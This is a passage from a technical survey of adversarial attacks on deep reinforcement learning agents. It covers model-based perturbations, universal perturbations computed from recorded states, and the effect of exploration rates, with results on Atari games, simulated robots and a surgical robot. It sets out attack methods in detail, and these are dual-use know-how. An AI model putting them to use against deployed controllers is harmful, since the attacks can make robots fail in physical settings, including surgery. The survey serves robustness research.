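In 2020, *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* introduced an attack of this kind for agents with continuous actions. The attack first trains a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses it to search for perturbations that bring the victim closer to a chosen unsafe state. On simulated robots, including a walker and a humanoid, it lowered performance more efficiently than attacks without a learned model.

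*Evaluating Robustness of Cooperative MARL* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to teams of agents that share a reward. In one test, four agents jointly controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and the adversary altered what one of them observed. The attack, c-MBA, uses a hand-picked failure state, such as a forward speed of zero, and takes 30 gradient steps to find the perturbation whose predicted next state is closest to that target. With a budget of b = 0.1, one attacked run earned a total reward of 367, compared with 2,646 without an attack and 903 under the strongest of three alternative attacks.

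Pham and colleagues trained the dynamics model on a million transitions per environment, some recorded with the trained policy and others with a random policy. They added the random ones so that the model would not overfit to the trained policy, but they don't give the share of random data. The failure states suggest another reason to include it. For the two-legged robot, the target was a body height of zero, meaning that it had fallen. A trained robot seldom falls, whereas one acting at random falls almost at once. But the robot acting at random falls from near its starting position, not from a full stride, so this mixture has the same gap as the third row of the table.

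The gap may not matter much for c-MBA, because the attack still worked with a crude model. Pham and colleagues compared three models on the four-legged robot, varying the amount of training data and the number of passes through it.

| Training | Prediction error on held-out data |
|---|---|
| None | 1.241 |
| 200,000 transitions, 1 pass | 0.79 |
| 1 million transitions, 1 pass | 0.69 |
| 1 million transitions, up to 100 passes | 0.33 |

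The attack did about equally well with all three trained models, even though the worst had more than twice the error of the best. A likely explanation is that c-MBA uses the model's prediction only to decide which way to push, so the prediction can be far off in size and still be useful. It also predicts only one step ahead, so errors don't build up over a long simulated run. The ablation covered one environment and varied the amount of data and training, but not the mixture of policies.

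Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, used rollouts of the kind in the last row of the earlier table. Their adversary places a patterned rectangle beside a simulated racetrack, meant to steer a passing car to a chosen spot within 25 steps. They recorded the trained driver while adding random noise of varying strength to each action, because a successfully attacked car reaches states that an undisturbed one doesn't, for example by leaving the road, and the model has to predict correctly what happens there.

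The method also trains the model and the pattern on different states, using noisy rollouts for the model and attacked rollouts for the pattern. In each of 1,000 rounds, the adversary returns the car to the same starting scene, drives it for 25 steps with the current pattern in view, and adjusts the pattern to bring the predicted images closer to the target image. The pattern therefore has to work only along one short stretch of track, whereas the model needs data from wherever an unfinished pattern might send the car. In all three driving scenarios, the optimised pattern brought the car to the intended place, though not always facing the intended way. Random patterns had little effect.

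Clean data can be enough, since the demonstration-guided attack on safe controllers worked with a dynamics model trained only on clean rollouts. For most environments, the model trained on 20 recorded episodes of 300 steps each. At the largest budget, the attack raised the average number of unsafe steps per episode from about 1 to 125 for a car that has to circle within a boundary, and from 0 to 256 for a drone that has to stay in a corridor below a speed limit. Clean data may have been enough here because the controllers' actions are continuous and vary from step to step, which gives the model some evidence of what actions do.

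The adversary in that attack does use other states, but for a different purpose. It trains an agent of its own in a matching environment and fits a danger score that should be −1 on states from the safe demonstrations and +1 on states from its own agent. With equal numbers of each and a perfect fit, the score of a state is

(p_agent − p_demo) / (p_agent + p_demo),

where p_agent and p_demo are the state's frequencies in the two samples. A score of 0.5 means that the state is three times as common in the agent's runs as in the demonstrations. The score is thus a measure of coverage, and the attack pushes the victim towards states that the demonstrations cover poorly. These are also the states for which the dynamics model has the least data. Predicting only one step ahead helps here too, since a single step can take the victim only a short way beyond what the model has learned.

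Attacks that compute perturbations directly have less need for unusual actions. *CIVA*, which attacks agents with a learned world model, prepares its perturbations on a clean rollout. It records which changes to each image lower the victim's estimate of future reward and keeps the 32 most important of 12,288 directions. During the attack it recomputes the combination of these directions for every image, so it can adapt to states outside the recording, but only within those 32 directions. It reduced the reward of a simulated walker by 26%. Every competing method had the same kind of preparation on clean rollouts, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether any of them would have done better with other states.

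### Comparisons between training samples

A brief search found no experiment that trained the same observation attack separately on on-policy and random-action states and compared the damage. A few studies have changed the training data in related ways.

The closest experiment, from the study of safe controllers, tested a defence in which the owner of a controller spoils the demonstrations before releasing them. The researchers contaminated the 20 episodes in five ways. Two used random-policy episodes for 25% or 50% of the data, and the other three added noise to the observations or actions. The researchers then refitted all the adversary's models and attacked the original victim.

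The results varied widely. For the circling car, the attack caused 0.71 to 1.25 times as many unsafe steps as it did with clean demonstrations. For a circling drone, it became weaker in 14 of 15 tests, falling to 0.15 to 0.70 of its original effect. For the drone in the corridor, it became 2.4 to 25 times stronger at the two smaller budgets, but from a weak baseline, since the original attack had done less damage at those budgets than random noise of the same size.

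These ranges combine the random-policy episodes with the added noise, so they don't isolate the effect of the random actions. They do suggest that prediction error is a poor guide to attack strength. Contamination raised the errors of the adversary's dynamics model and of its substitute for the victim's policy up to a hundredfold, but the attack on the circling car stayed about as strong. Pham and colleagues' ablation supports the same conclusion.

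The same study also tested whether the demonstrations have to come from the victim, by attacking one controller with demonstrations from another trained independently for the same task. Across 33 tests, the median attack caused 1.03 times as many unsafe steps as it did with the victim's own demonstrations. Attacks using the other controller's demonstrations beat random noise in 25 of the tests, compared with 19 for attacks using the victim's own. Two good controllers for the same task probably visit much the same states, so this is weaker evidence against on-policy states than it may seem. The results do mean that an adversary can often do without recordings of the particular victim.

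The victim's own demonstrations were clearly the worse choice in one task, where a car had to stay in a corridor and below a speed limit. Fewer than one in a thousand steps in the held-out data were unsafe. For one pair of controllers, the adversary failed to learn a useful danger score from each victim's own runs but learned one from the other controller's. At b = 0.10, switching to the other controller's runs raised the number of unsafe steps from about 5 to 102 for one victim and from 0 to 130 for the other. When the states that matter are this rare, using different rollouts may help more than matching the victim more closely.

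*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an attack on recordings of earlier attacks and compares four methods of generating those recordings, including the fast gradient sign method. The researchers collected 20,000 trajectories with each method on Pong and another Atari game, and found that for most of the methods the choice made no obvious difference. They also argue that combining data from several methods can make the learned attack stronger because the perturbations are more varied. All of these trajectories came from a trained victim under attack, so even the narrowest included both skilled play and some mistakes.

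## How the exploration rate changes the sample and the attack

A mixed rollout can include both states far into a task and states that follow a mistake. The exploration rate ε, the probability of a random action at each step, sets the balance between the two. Even at ε = 0.01, nearly half of the sample can come from states that follow at least one random mistake when the discount factor is 0.99.

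### Three kinds of randomness

An attack experiment can involve three kinds of randomness, and papers use similar words for all of them.

| Randomness | When it occurs | Still there during the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions that the adversary inserts | While the adversary records states | No |
| Exploration by the victim | While the victim learns | No, but it has shaped the victim's weights |
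| Randomness in the environment | Always | Yes |

The random actions in a mixed rollout stop when the attack begins, so a high ε can fill the sample with states that the victim will never reach.

A learning agent also takes random actions to learn their effects. DQN agents usually begin by acting entirely at random and reduce the share of random actions, ε, as they improve. This method is called ε-greedy exploration. Exploration during training affects an attack only through the victim's final weights. An agent trained at ε = 0.1 can still produce clean rollouts when run at ε = 0. Any randomness that a trained agent keeps is part of its policy, so clean rollouts include it. Behzadan and Munir (2018) point out in *The Faults in Our π∗s* that many trained agents keep some randomness, which makes an attack harder to tell apart from ordinary behaviour.

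Environments can also add randomness. With "sticky actions", a common setting for Atari games, the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking its new one, usually with a probability of 25%. This repetition is part of the transition rule, so clean rollouts already show the victim recovering from actions it did not choose.

In a deterministic environment, a victim that always starts from the same position and always takes the action its policy ranks highest plays the same game every time, so a hundred clean rollouts contain no more distinct states than one. Inserting a few random actions is an easy way to vary the states.

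### How quickly deviations build up

Suppose the victim always takes its preferred action and has |A| actions to choose from. A random draw picks the preferred action anyway with probability 1/|A|, so the probability that a given step deviates from the victim's choice is

q = ε(1 − 1/|A|).

The share of the discounted sample that comes after at least one deviation follows in three steps:

1. The state at step t follows t actions, and the probability that none of them deviated is (1 − q)ᵗ.
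2. Step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ in the visitation distribution. Adding up (1 − γ)γᵗ(1 − q)ᵗ over all steps gives the share of the sample before any deviation, which is (1 − γ)/(1 − γ + γq).
3. The rest of the sample comes after at least one deviation, and its share is γq/(1 − γ + γq).

The table applies this formula to a victim with six actions and γ = 0.99. The last column gives the same share for an adversary who ignores the discount and draws states evenly from rollouts of 1,000 steps.

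| ε | Average number of steps to the first deviation | Share after a deviation, discounted | Share after a deviation, drawn evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,200 | 8% | 32% |
| 0.01 | 120 | 45% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 24 | 80% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 94% | 99% |

The shares are so high because a single deviation makes every later step of the rollout count as coming after a deviation. At γ = 0.99, half of the discounted sample comes after a deviation once ε reaches about 0.012.

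Each share in the table is an upper limit on how much the random actions change the visitation distribution, measured by total variation distance. If a clean rollout and a mixed rollout start in the same state and the environment's random outcomes are the same in both, the rollouts are identical until the first deviation, so only the states after it can differ. The limit also holds for a victim that randomises its own actions, because replacing one of them with a uniform draw then changes less.

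The actual change is often much smaller than the limit because a skilled victim recovers. In the corridor without doors, for example, one wrong step only puts the victim two cells behind on the same path. The change equals the limit only if a mistake permanently sends the victim into states it would otherwise never visit.

A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose the victim needs five steps to recover from a deviation, so only the last five actions matter. With six actions again, the states well into a rollout divide as follows.

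| ε | No deviation in the last five actions | One deviation | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0.07% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 18% | 1.6% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 24% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

At ε = 0.01, only 4% of the states are still disturbed, although the formula allows for 45%. States that follow a single mistake are most common when q is one divided by the recovery time. This happens at ε = 0.24 if recovery takes five steps, as it does here, and at ε = 0.06 if it takes 20. At higher exploration rates, the victim makes its next mistake before it has recovered from the last one.

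In tasks where any deviation ends the run, only 1.5% of mixed rollouts last 500 steps at ε = 0.01, compared with 66% at ε = 0.001. The adversary then needs a very low exploration rate, or a different way of adding mistakes, to record late states.

### Softmax, Gaussian noise and bursts

An ε-greedy rollout makes a disastrous mistake as readily as a harmless one. Softmax exploration instead chooses each action with probability

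P(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ),

where the temperature τ controls the amount of randomness. At a very low temperature, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value, and at a very high one it acts almost uniformly at random.

ε-greedy and softmax rollouts contain different mistakes. In a version of Pong with two actions, the action values might be 0.50 and 0.49 while the ball is far away, and 0.50 and −0.50 just before it passes the paddle. At ε = 0.1, an ε-greedy rollout takes the worse action 5% of the time in both cases. At a temperature of τ = 0.1, a softmax rollout takes it 48% of the time when the ball is far away, but only about once in 22,000 times when the ball is close. Softmax therefore adds variety while staying close to skilled play, but it almost never includes the serious mistakes that an effective attack would cause. The right temperature also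 depends on the scale of the action values, so the same τ can produce very different amounts of randomness in two victims.

For agents with continuous actions, researchers usually add Gaussian noise. Every action then deviates a little, so q = 1 and the formula gives an uninformative 99%. It is more useful to measure how far the noise carries the victim from its usual path. If the errors add up, independent noise of typical size σ displaces the victim by about 10σ after 100 steps, because most of the errors cancel, while an attack that pushes by σ in the same direction every time displaces it by 100σ. Noise correlated from one step to the next comes closer to the attack's displacement, and Behzadan and Munir mention in their survey that researchers use such noise in continuous control to preserve momentum.

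Weak exploration may have limited one early attack. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an adversary altered a learner's rewards to make the learner take chosen actions in certain target states. In four experiments, the adversary never succeeded in all the target states when it explored with Gaussian noise alone. It succeeded only in some that the learner visited often. The researchers suspect that this exploration did not reach the others. The adversary was highly effective when it started from a hand-designed strategy that led the learner to those states.

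Another option is a burst, in which the adversary lets the victim play normally up to a chosen step, inserts a few random actions in a row, and then returns control to the victim. This separates how far into the task a mistake happens from how severe it is, which ε ties together. With six actions and ε = 0.05, the probability that five particular steps in a row all deviate is about one in eight million, compared with 40% in a burst of five random actions. If the adversary picks the starting step uniformly over the length of a rollout, late mistakes are as common in the sample as early ones. A second trained policy can also replace the random actions, as in RAT's switch between two policies.

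### The expected effect on an attack

No experiment has tested the following predictions directly. They follow from the definitions and from the examples above.

A little randomness should help an adversary who prepares an attack in advance, because clean rollouts contain few of the states that follow mistakes. One way to choose a rate is to match the number of mistakes. If the attack flips 5% of the victim's actions, then q = 0.05, which means ε = 0.06 with six actions. This matches how often mistakes happen but not which mistakes they are, and random actions are a poor imitation of a consistent push at any ε. An attack might drive a paddle upwards for ten steps in a row, but even if every action is random, ten draws from six actions all pick one particular action only about once in 60 million tries.

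Too much randomness causes two problems. Fewer of the recorded states are useful, though the adversary can often make up for this by recording more. The sample also contains the wrong proportion of each kind of state, which a larger sample doesn't correct. A universal perturbation, whose size is limited, is then partly optimized for states that the victim never meets.

The earlier example of perturbations X and Y shows roughly when this becomes a problem. Y flips more actions than X whenever common states make up more than two thirds of the sample. Suppose that common states make up 95% of an undisturbed rollout, and that every state within five steps of a deviation counts as rare. Once ε exceeds about 0.08, X flips more actions on the sample, although Y is still better against a victim that spends 95% of its time in common states.

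The best ε also depends on what the adversary is fitting. A dynamics model has to predict the results of actions that the victim would not choose, so it can benefit from a much higher ε than the perturbation does. An adversary who needs both can record a separate sample for each.

In several situations, the best ε should be zero:

- The victim's actions have no influence on what it observes next, as with an image classifier. Clean states and attacked states then have the same distribution.
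- The adversary plans to attack only once, at a moment that comes up in normal play, and cares only about the action at that moment.
- The environment already causes enough mistakes, for example through sticky actions.
- The adversary can record attacked rollouts. These contain the mistakes that the attack really causes, and random actions would only dilute them. An adversary that is itself a reinforcement-learning agent is an exception, because it has to explore to discover better attacks.

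A tester who wants to measure the harm from an attack should also set ε to zero during the test. Random actions lower the victim's return by themselves, and that loss would look like an effect of the attack.

### What experiments have measured

Several searches found no experiment that recorded attack data at different exploration rates and compared the resulting attacks. A direct test would vary only ε, keeping the victim, the number of recorded states and the perturbation budget the same, and measure the victim's return under each attack.

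The closest example uses a single exploration schedule. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, trained a network to compute a perturbation for each observation in Pong. They wanted the perturbations to make the victim send the ball to the middle fifth of the opponent's edge, rather than make it lose. They treated the attack network and the victim as one DQN agent, kept the victim's weights fixed, and rewarded the combined agent each time the ball hit that target. During training, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over 40 million frames and then stayed there.

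The tests of the attack used no random actions and consisted of five runs of 40,000 frames for each of eight victims. The undisturbed victims accidentally hit the middle about 100 times per run. Under attack, they hit it about as often as agents that had learned this goal from scratch.

With six actions and γ = 0.99, the formula implies that at the final rate of 10%, up to 89% of the discounted sample came after a random deviation. The real figure is somewhat lower because some of the six actions have the same effect in Pong. The attack still worked without random actions. This suggests that drawing most of the sample from after a deviation does little harm when the victim recovers quickly and the attack computes a new perturbation for each observation. The experiment can't show whether a rate of 1% or 50% would have worked better.

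Other attacks need no exploration rate because they record only what the victim does by itself. The adversary in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), for example, watches the victim for one episode. The main training set in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* is a fixed mixture of 40,000 trajectories, with a fifth from each of four attack methods and a fifth with random noise added to the observations. Random noise usually changes far fewer actions than an attack of the same size, so that last fifth may be close to the victim's normal play.

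The best measurements of the mixture's effect come from a defence, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), which trains agents to withstand attacks using a store of recorded experience. In one experiment, the researchers varied how often the agent acted on altered observations while collecting this experience. They then tested the trained agents against eight kinds of disturbance, including learned attacks, and recorded the lowest average return.

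| Robot | Share of data collection under attack | Return without an attack | Lowest return when disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 9,083 | 1,290 |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 7,782 | 2,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 6,100 | 3,329 |
| Ant | 0% | 6,062 | 40 |
| Ant | 50% | 6,719 | 2,757 |

On HalfCheetah, collecting more of the training data under attack made the agent more robust but worse at its normal task. On Ant, collecting half of the data under attack improved both robustness and normal performance, but collecting all of it under attack made the agent so pessimistic that its training failed. The researchers suggest that training on clean experience alone prepares an agent only for one-step attacks that begin in a good state.

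The same gap should affect an adversary who uses only clean states. But the experiment varied attacked actions rather than random ones, and it trained victims rather than attacks. It supports including some states that follow mistakes, but it doesn't show which value of ε is best.

### Exploration while the victim was learning

Other studies examine whether the way an agent explores during training makes it easier to attack later. Behzadan and Munir call this secure exploration in their survey, to distinguish it from safe exploration, which means avoiding accidents while the agent learns.

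The first studies compared ε-greedy exploration with parameter noise, which adds randomness to the network's weights instead of the agent's actions. The agent then always takes the action that its noisy network ranks highest. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, tested both methods on Breakout and Pong. They attacked the agents late in training, altering each observation with a fixed probability. Both types of agent recovered when this probability was 0.2 or 0.4, but not when it was 0.8 or 1. The agents with parameter noise recovered sooner, but the ε-greedy agents' performance fell less before it recovered. The ε-greedy agents also did better when the researchers attacked every observation at test time. The proposed explanation is that their slower recovery exposed them to a greater variety of altered observations.

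About six months later, the same researchers found the opposite in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018). Parameter noise reduced the damage from test-time attacks in all three games they tested, which they list as Enduro, Assault and Blackout, in both white-box and black-box settings. "Blackout" may be a slip for Breakout, in which case the two studies have conflicting results for the same game. Their perturbation budgets were almost identical, at 0.004 and 1/255. Unlike the later study, the earlier one included agents that had already trained under attack. The later study also trained only two agents of each type per game, so chance could explain part of the disagreement. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists parameter noise among the methods for making agents robust, but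 these two studies leave it unclear whether it works.

Tretschk and colleagues found a related difference by accident. Three of their victims had trained for 200 million frames, with random actions falling to 1%, and the other five for 80 million frames, with random actions staying at 10%. A fast gradient sign attack forced its chosen action 49% to 61% of the time on the first group and 86% to 95% on the second. Tretschk and colleagues suspect that both the longer training and the different exploration made the first group harder to attack, but the two factors changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

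In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) tried to direct a learner's random actions towards the mistakes that an adversary would want. Their method reverses softmax's preference, giving an action more weight the further its value falls below that of the best action. In the two-action Pong example, the worse action would have a weight of more than 99.99% when the ball is about to pass the paddle. They tested the method only on CartPole, an easy task in which a cart has to balance a pole. An adversary that learned to attack the resulting agent did less harm and used more perturbations than one attacking an ε-greedy agent after the same amount of training. The same weighting could help an adversary record what follows serious mistakes, which softmax leaves out.

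In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (Majadas, García and Fernández, 2021), agents that explored less withstood corrupted rewards better. Agents learned to reach goals on 50 grids of 20 by 20 cells, with the exploration rate ε fixed at values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. After 1,000 episodes, an adversary began to reverse the sign of the reward at the goal with a given probability. At a probability of 0.3, all the agents got worse, and only those with low exploration rates partly recovered. Softmax agents did not recover. Above 0.4, the adversary destroyed every policy. Agents whose ε fell gradually from 1 to 0 resisted best, and coped with probabilities below 0.3 even when the attack began in the first episode.

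Majadas and colleagues explain that agents with a low ε reach the goal more often and so still collect more true rewards than false ones. This mechanism is specific to attacks on rewards during learning, so it doesn't imply that such agents would also resist changes to their observations after training. The researchers measured performance while the agents were still exploring, so a high ε lowered scores even without an attack.

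Exploration during training can also hide a faulty policy. Nodari (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect keys and open two doors in a small grid world. A reward machine, a diagram of the task's stages, tracked their progress. The agents trained with ε = 0.1, and the environment gave each action a further 10% chance of a random outcome. Most of the agents trained by the standard method learned to walk into a wall in some cells of the hallway, and during training a random move eventually freed them. When Nodari tested them without exploratory actions, they completed the task only about 30% of the time. Nodari discarded all but one of these agents before testing any attacks, because their failures would have made the attacks look more effective than they were.

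With a victim like this, ε changes the sample far more than the recovery model predicts. At ε = 0.1, random moves free the agent from the wall and let it reach later parts of the task, whereas many clean rollouts would record the same few hallway cells repeatedly. An adversary can detect the problem by comparing the victim's success rates at ε = 0 and at the planned ε. If the victim succeeds more often with random actions, the mixed rollouts come from a more capable agent than the one under attack.

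## Fixed perturbations computed from recorded states

A universal perturbation depends more on the recorded states than other observation attacks do, because the adversary can't adjust it once the attack begins. It also has to work in states the victim hasn't reached yet, and the recorded states are the adversary's only evidence of what those will look like.

### One perturbation for the whole sample

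Let s₁, …, s_N be the recorded observations and a(s) the action that the victim prefers when it observes s. The adversary looks for the perturbation r that maximises the flip rate on the sample,

F(r) = (1/N) × (the number of recorded states with a(sᵢ + r) ≠ a(sᵢ)),

while keeping every entry of r between −b and b. Because F only counts states, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Many methods therefore maximise an average loss instead:

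L(r) = (1/N) Σᵢ J(sᵢ + r, a(sᵢ)),

where J grows as the victim's original action becomes less likely.

Each recorded state has a weight of 1/N, so the more often a kind of state appears in the sample, the more it influences the result. Suppose brightening one pixel raises the loss in 70% of the recorded states and lowers it by the same amount in the other 30%. The average gradient is positive, so a method that follows its sign brightens the pixel by the full budget in every state, including the 30% where this helps the victim. If the proportions were reversed, the method would darken the pixel. The sample determines the direction of change in this way for each of the 28,224 pixel values in a Pong observation.

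*When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) uses a single visible patch to attack robots that follow written instructions, and averages over random placements of the patch as well as over the images in a task. A targeted adversary can also prepare several fixed perturbations. CopyCAT uses one for each action that the adversary may want to force.

### Building the perturbation state by state

The standard algorithm comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who designed it for image classifiers. Applied to an agent, it has five steps:

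1. Start with r = 0.
2. Take the next recorded state s. If r already changes the victim's action there, move on to the next state.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δr that makes the victim's action at s + r + Δr differ from its action at s.
4. Add Δr to r, and cut back any entry that now exceeds the budget b.
5. After the last state, compute the flip rate on the sample. Stop if it has reached a chosen target or if the number of passes has reached its limit. Otherwise, go through the states again.

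Step 3 uses an older method, DeepFool, which treats the action values as linear near the current observation. Let g be the gap between the values of the preferred action and a rival action, and let w be the gradient of the rival's value minus the gradient of the preferred action's value. The smallest change that closes the gap is then

Δr = (g / ‖w‖²) w,

which has length g/‖w‖. For example, a gap of 0.02 and a gradient of length 0.5 require a change of length 0.04. DeepFool chooses the rival that needs the shortest change, and repeats the calculation until the action flips, because the values are only approximately linear.

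Cutting r back in step 4 can undo a flip in an earlier state, so the algorithm needs several passes. The order of the states also affects the result. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the images for one classifier, they obtained five different perturbations. The similarity between any two was at most 0.1, where 1 means the same pattern.

The algorithm can meet its stopping rule even if the perturbation r fails in every state of one kind. With a target of 95%, it can stop while r still fails in 5% of the recorded states. If states that follow a mistake make up 3% of the sample, r may fail in all of them.

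A fixed perturbation for image classifiers soon stops improving as more images are used to compute it. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) used 500 images to compute a perturbation that changed about 90% of three classifiers' answers, close to its result with 10,000. Each frame in an agent's recordings adds less information than a separate image, because consecutive frames are almost identical.

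### An attack computed from one episode

*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, by Tekgul and colleagues, adapts this algorithm to agents. The adversary has a copy of the victim's network but can't reset the game or return to an earlier state. It watches one clean episode, stores every state and computes the perturbation offline. Adding the perturbation during the attack takes 0.027 milliseconds, and about 16 milliseconds pass between frames when a DQN agent plays Pong. The fast gradient sign method is also quick enough, at 1.3 milliseconds, but it needs the complete four-frame observation first, so the adversary would have to rewrite frames that the victim has already stored.

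Before computing the perturbation, the adversary filters the recording to keep critical states, where the choice of action matters most. It converts each state's action values into probabilities with a softmax and calculates the variance of these probabilities across the actions. A state s stays in the sample if

Var[softmax(Q(s, ·))] ≥ the average of this variance over the episode.

In the two-action version of Pong, action values of 0.50 and 0.49 while the ball is far away become probabilities of 0.5025 and 0.4975, with a variance of about 0.000006. Action values of 0.50 and −0.50 just before the ball passes the paddle become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, with a variance of 0.053. If the ball is close in 10% of the states, the average variance is about 0.005 and the filter keeps exactly those states.

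The filter thus departs by design from the victim's visitation distribution. The performance difference lemma supports this in principle, since a state's contribution to the loss depends on how much a wrong action there reduces the return, as well as on how often the state is visited. But the filter is a crude way to apply the lemma. It ignores a state just below the threshold, and the variance doesn't show which action the perturbation will produce. The filter also treats large gaps such as 10 and 100 as equally important, because the softmax turns both into probabilities of almost exactly 1 and 0.

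Tekgul and colleagues tested three variants:

- **State-wide (UAP-S).** Each of the four frames in an observation gets its own pattern, so the perturbation has 28,224 entries. The adversary has to know which position each frame will occupy.
- **Observation-wide (UAP-O).** All four frames get the same pattern of 7,056 entries, which the algorithm finds by averaging the gradients over the four frames. The adversary can add it to every frame without keeping track of positions.
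- **Averaged gradients (OSFW(U)).** The adversary averages the loss gradient over the first k states of the unfiltered episode and moves every pixel by b in the direction of the average's sign. This takes a single step. For the DQN agent in Pong it needed about 5 seconds, compared with 36 for the state-wide variant and 138 for the observation-wide one.

The third variant modifies OSFW, an earlier attack that had to pause the game during each episode to compute a new perturbation.

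The experiments tested agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The state-wide perturbation cut the return by more than half in every case once b reached 0.004. At b = 0.01 (about two and a half brightness levels in an 8-bit image), all the attacks destroyed the performance of every agent except the PPO agent in Freeway. Random noise had little effect. The table gives the DQN agents' average returns over ten episodes.

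| Game and budget | No attack | Fast gradient sign, new for each state | State-wide | Observation-wide | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 0.01 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −19.8 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.02 | 21.0 | −19.9 | −20.8 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, 0.05 | 21.0 | −20.5 | −20.6 | −20.0 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, 0.01 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Freeway, 0.02 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
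| Freeway, 0.05 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

The variant without the filter did at least as well as the two filtered ones, although it used only the opening of the episode. This doesn't show that the filter is useless, because the variants also use different algorithms and most scores are close to the lowest possible.

These agents had no defence. A Pong agent that Zhang and colleagues hardened in their 2020 study still won every point at b = 0.01, but lost nearly every point at b = 0.02. The attack also needed much larger budgets, of about 0.2, against simulated walking robots. There the adversary had no separate value for each action, so it could only lower the victim's estimate of how good its state was, which doesn't necessarily lead to a worse action.

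### What one episode can represent

Tekgul and colleagues point out that episodes of an Atari game are much alike. Their Pong results suggest that a single clean episode can be enough to compute an attack that leads to very different play. The undisturbed DQN agent won all its test games 21–0, so the recorded episode almost certainly contained no missed ball. Under the state-wide attack at b = 0.01, the agent lost every game 0–21. The perturbation therefore kept working through a long series of mistakes that the recorded episode didn't include. Pong makes this easier than many tasks would, because a new serve after each lost point returns the agent to familiar positions.

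One episode is a weaker basis for computing a fixed perturbation when episodes differ. The original OSFW attack, which uses only the first states of each episode, gave erratic results against one Breakout agent and one Freeway agent. Tekgul and colleagues attribute the Breakout result to changes in the agent's behaviour between episodes, and the Freeway result to too little information in the opening states. A robot that works in many buildings would pose a bigger problem, since one run covers only one route through one building.

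The researchers also tried the averaged-gradient variant on an image classifier, as a stand-in for a less predictable environment. It changed at most 30% of the answers, compared with 78% for the state-by-state algorithm. They conclude that the state-by-state algorithm should mislead agents more in complex environments, but a classifier has no episodes, so this is only indirect evidence.

### Perturbations computed from human demonstrations

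More recent attacks often target robots trained by behaviour cloning, in which they imitate recorded demonstrations without a reward. The adversary can then use the victim's training data as the sample of states. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) does this for a simulated robot arm, using demonstrations by skilled people. Its algorithm sums the loss gradient over all the demonstrations, moves every pixel a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, clips the perturbation to the budget and repeats. The loss measures how far the victim's output is from the demonstrator's action, so the adversary doesn't have to assume that the victim's own choice is correct.

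With b = 0.0625, the attack worked against most of the five types of cloned policy. In the easiest task, lifting a cube, it cut the success rate of a plain network from 97% to 7%, and that of a diffusion policy, which produces its actions by removing noise step by step, from 100% to 47%. The success rate of implicit behaviour cloning fell only from 76% to 69%. In the other two tasks, moving a can into a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod, no policy succeeded in more than 5% of attempts under attack. Kalra and colleagues explain that lifting the cube leaves more room for error.

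Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, ran similar attacks on a physical surgical robot working on artificial tissue. An experienced operator had demonstrated 80 trials of debridement, in which the gripper moves a piece of foam from a wound model to a container, and 100 trials of suturing. The researchers compared three attacks that need different kinds of access:

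- **Offline dataset attack.** The adversary uses the demonstrations and the policy's weights to compute one fixed perturbation, and needs no access to the live video until it adds the perturbation.
- **Online inference attack.** The adversary uses the weights and the current image to compute a new perturbation in several steps. This took between 0.08 and 5.3 seconds per image.
- **Generator attack.** The adversary trains a small network on the demonstrations, and this network then produces a perturbation for each live image in 4 to 20 milliseconds.

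The table shows successes out of ten trials when the aim was to disrupt the task. ACT, Diffusion Policy and π₀ are widely used types of robot policy.

| Task and policy | No attack | Random noise | Offline dataset | Online inference | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement, Diffusion Policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Debridement, π₀ | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
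| Suturing, ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, Diffusion Policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, π₀ | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In total, the fixed perturbation reduced successes from 43 to 17 out of 60, while the other two attacks left none. Jin and colleagues suggest that a fixed perturbation adapts poorly to observations outside the demonstrations. But the generator learned from the same demonstrations and made every trial fail, so the demonstrations must contain enough information for a strong attack. The generator's advantage may come from adapting to each image, or from making larger changes, since it had no fixed limit on their size and often changed the image more visibly.

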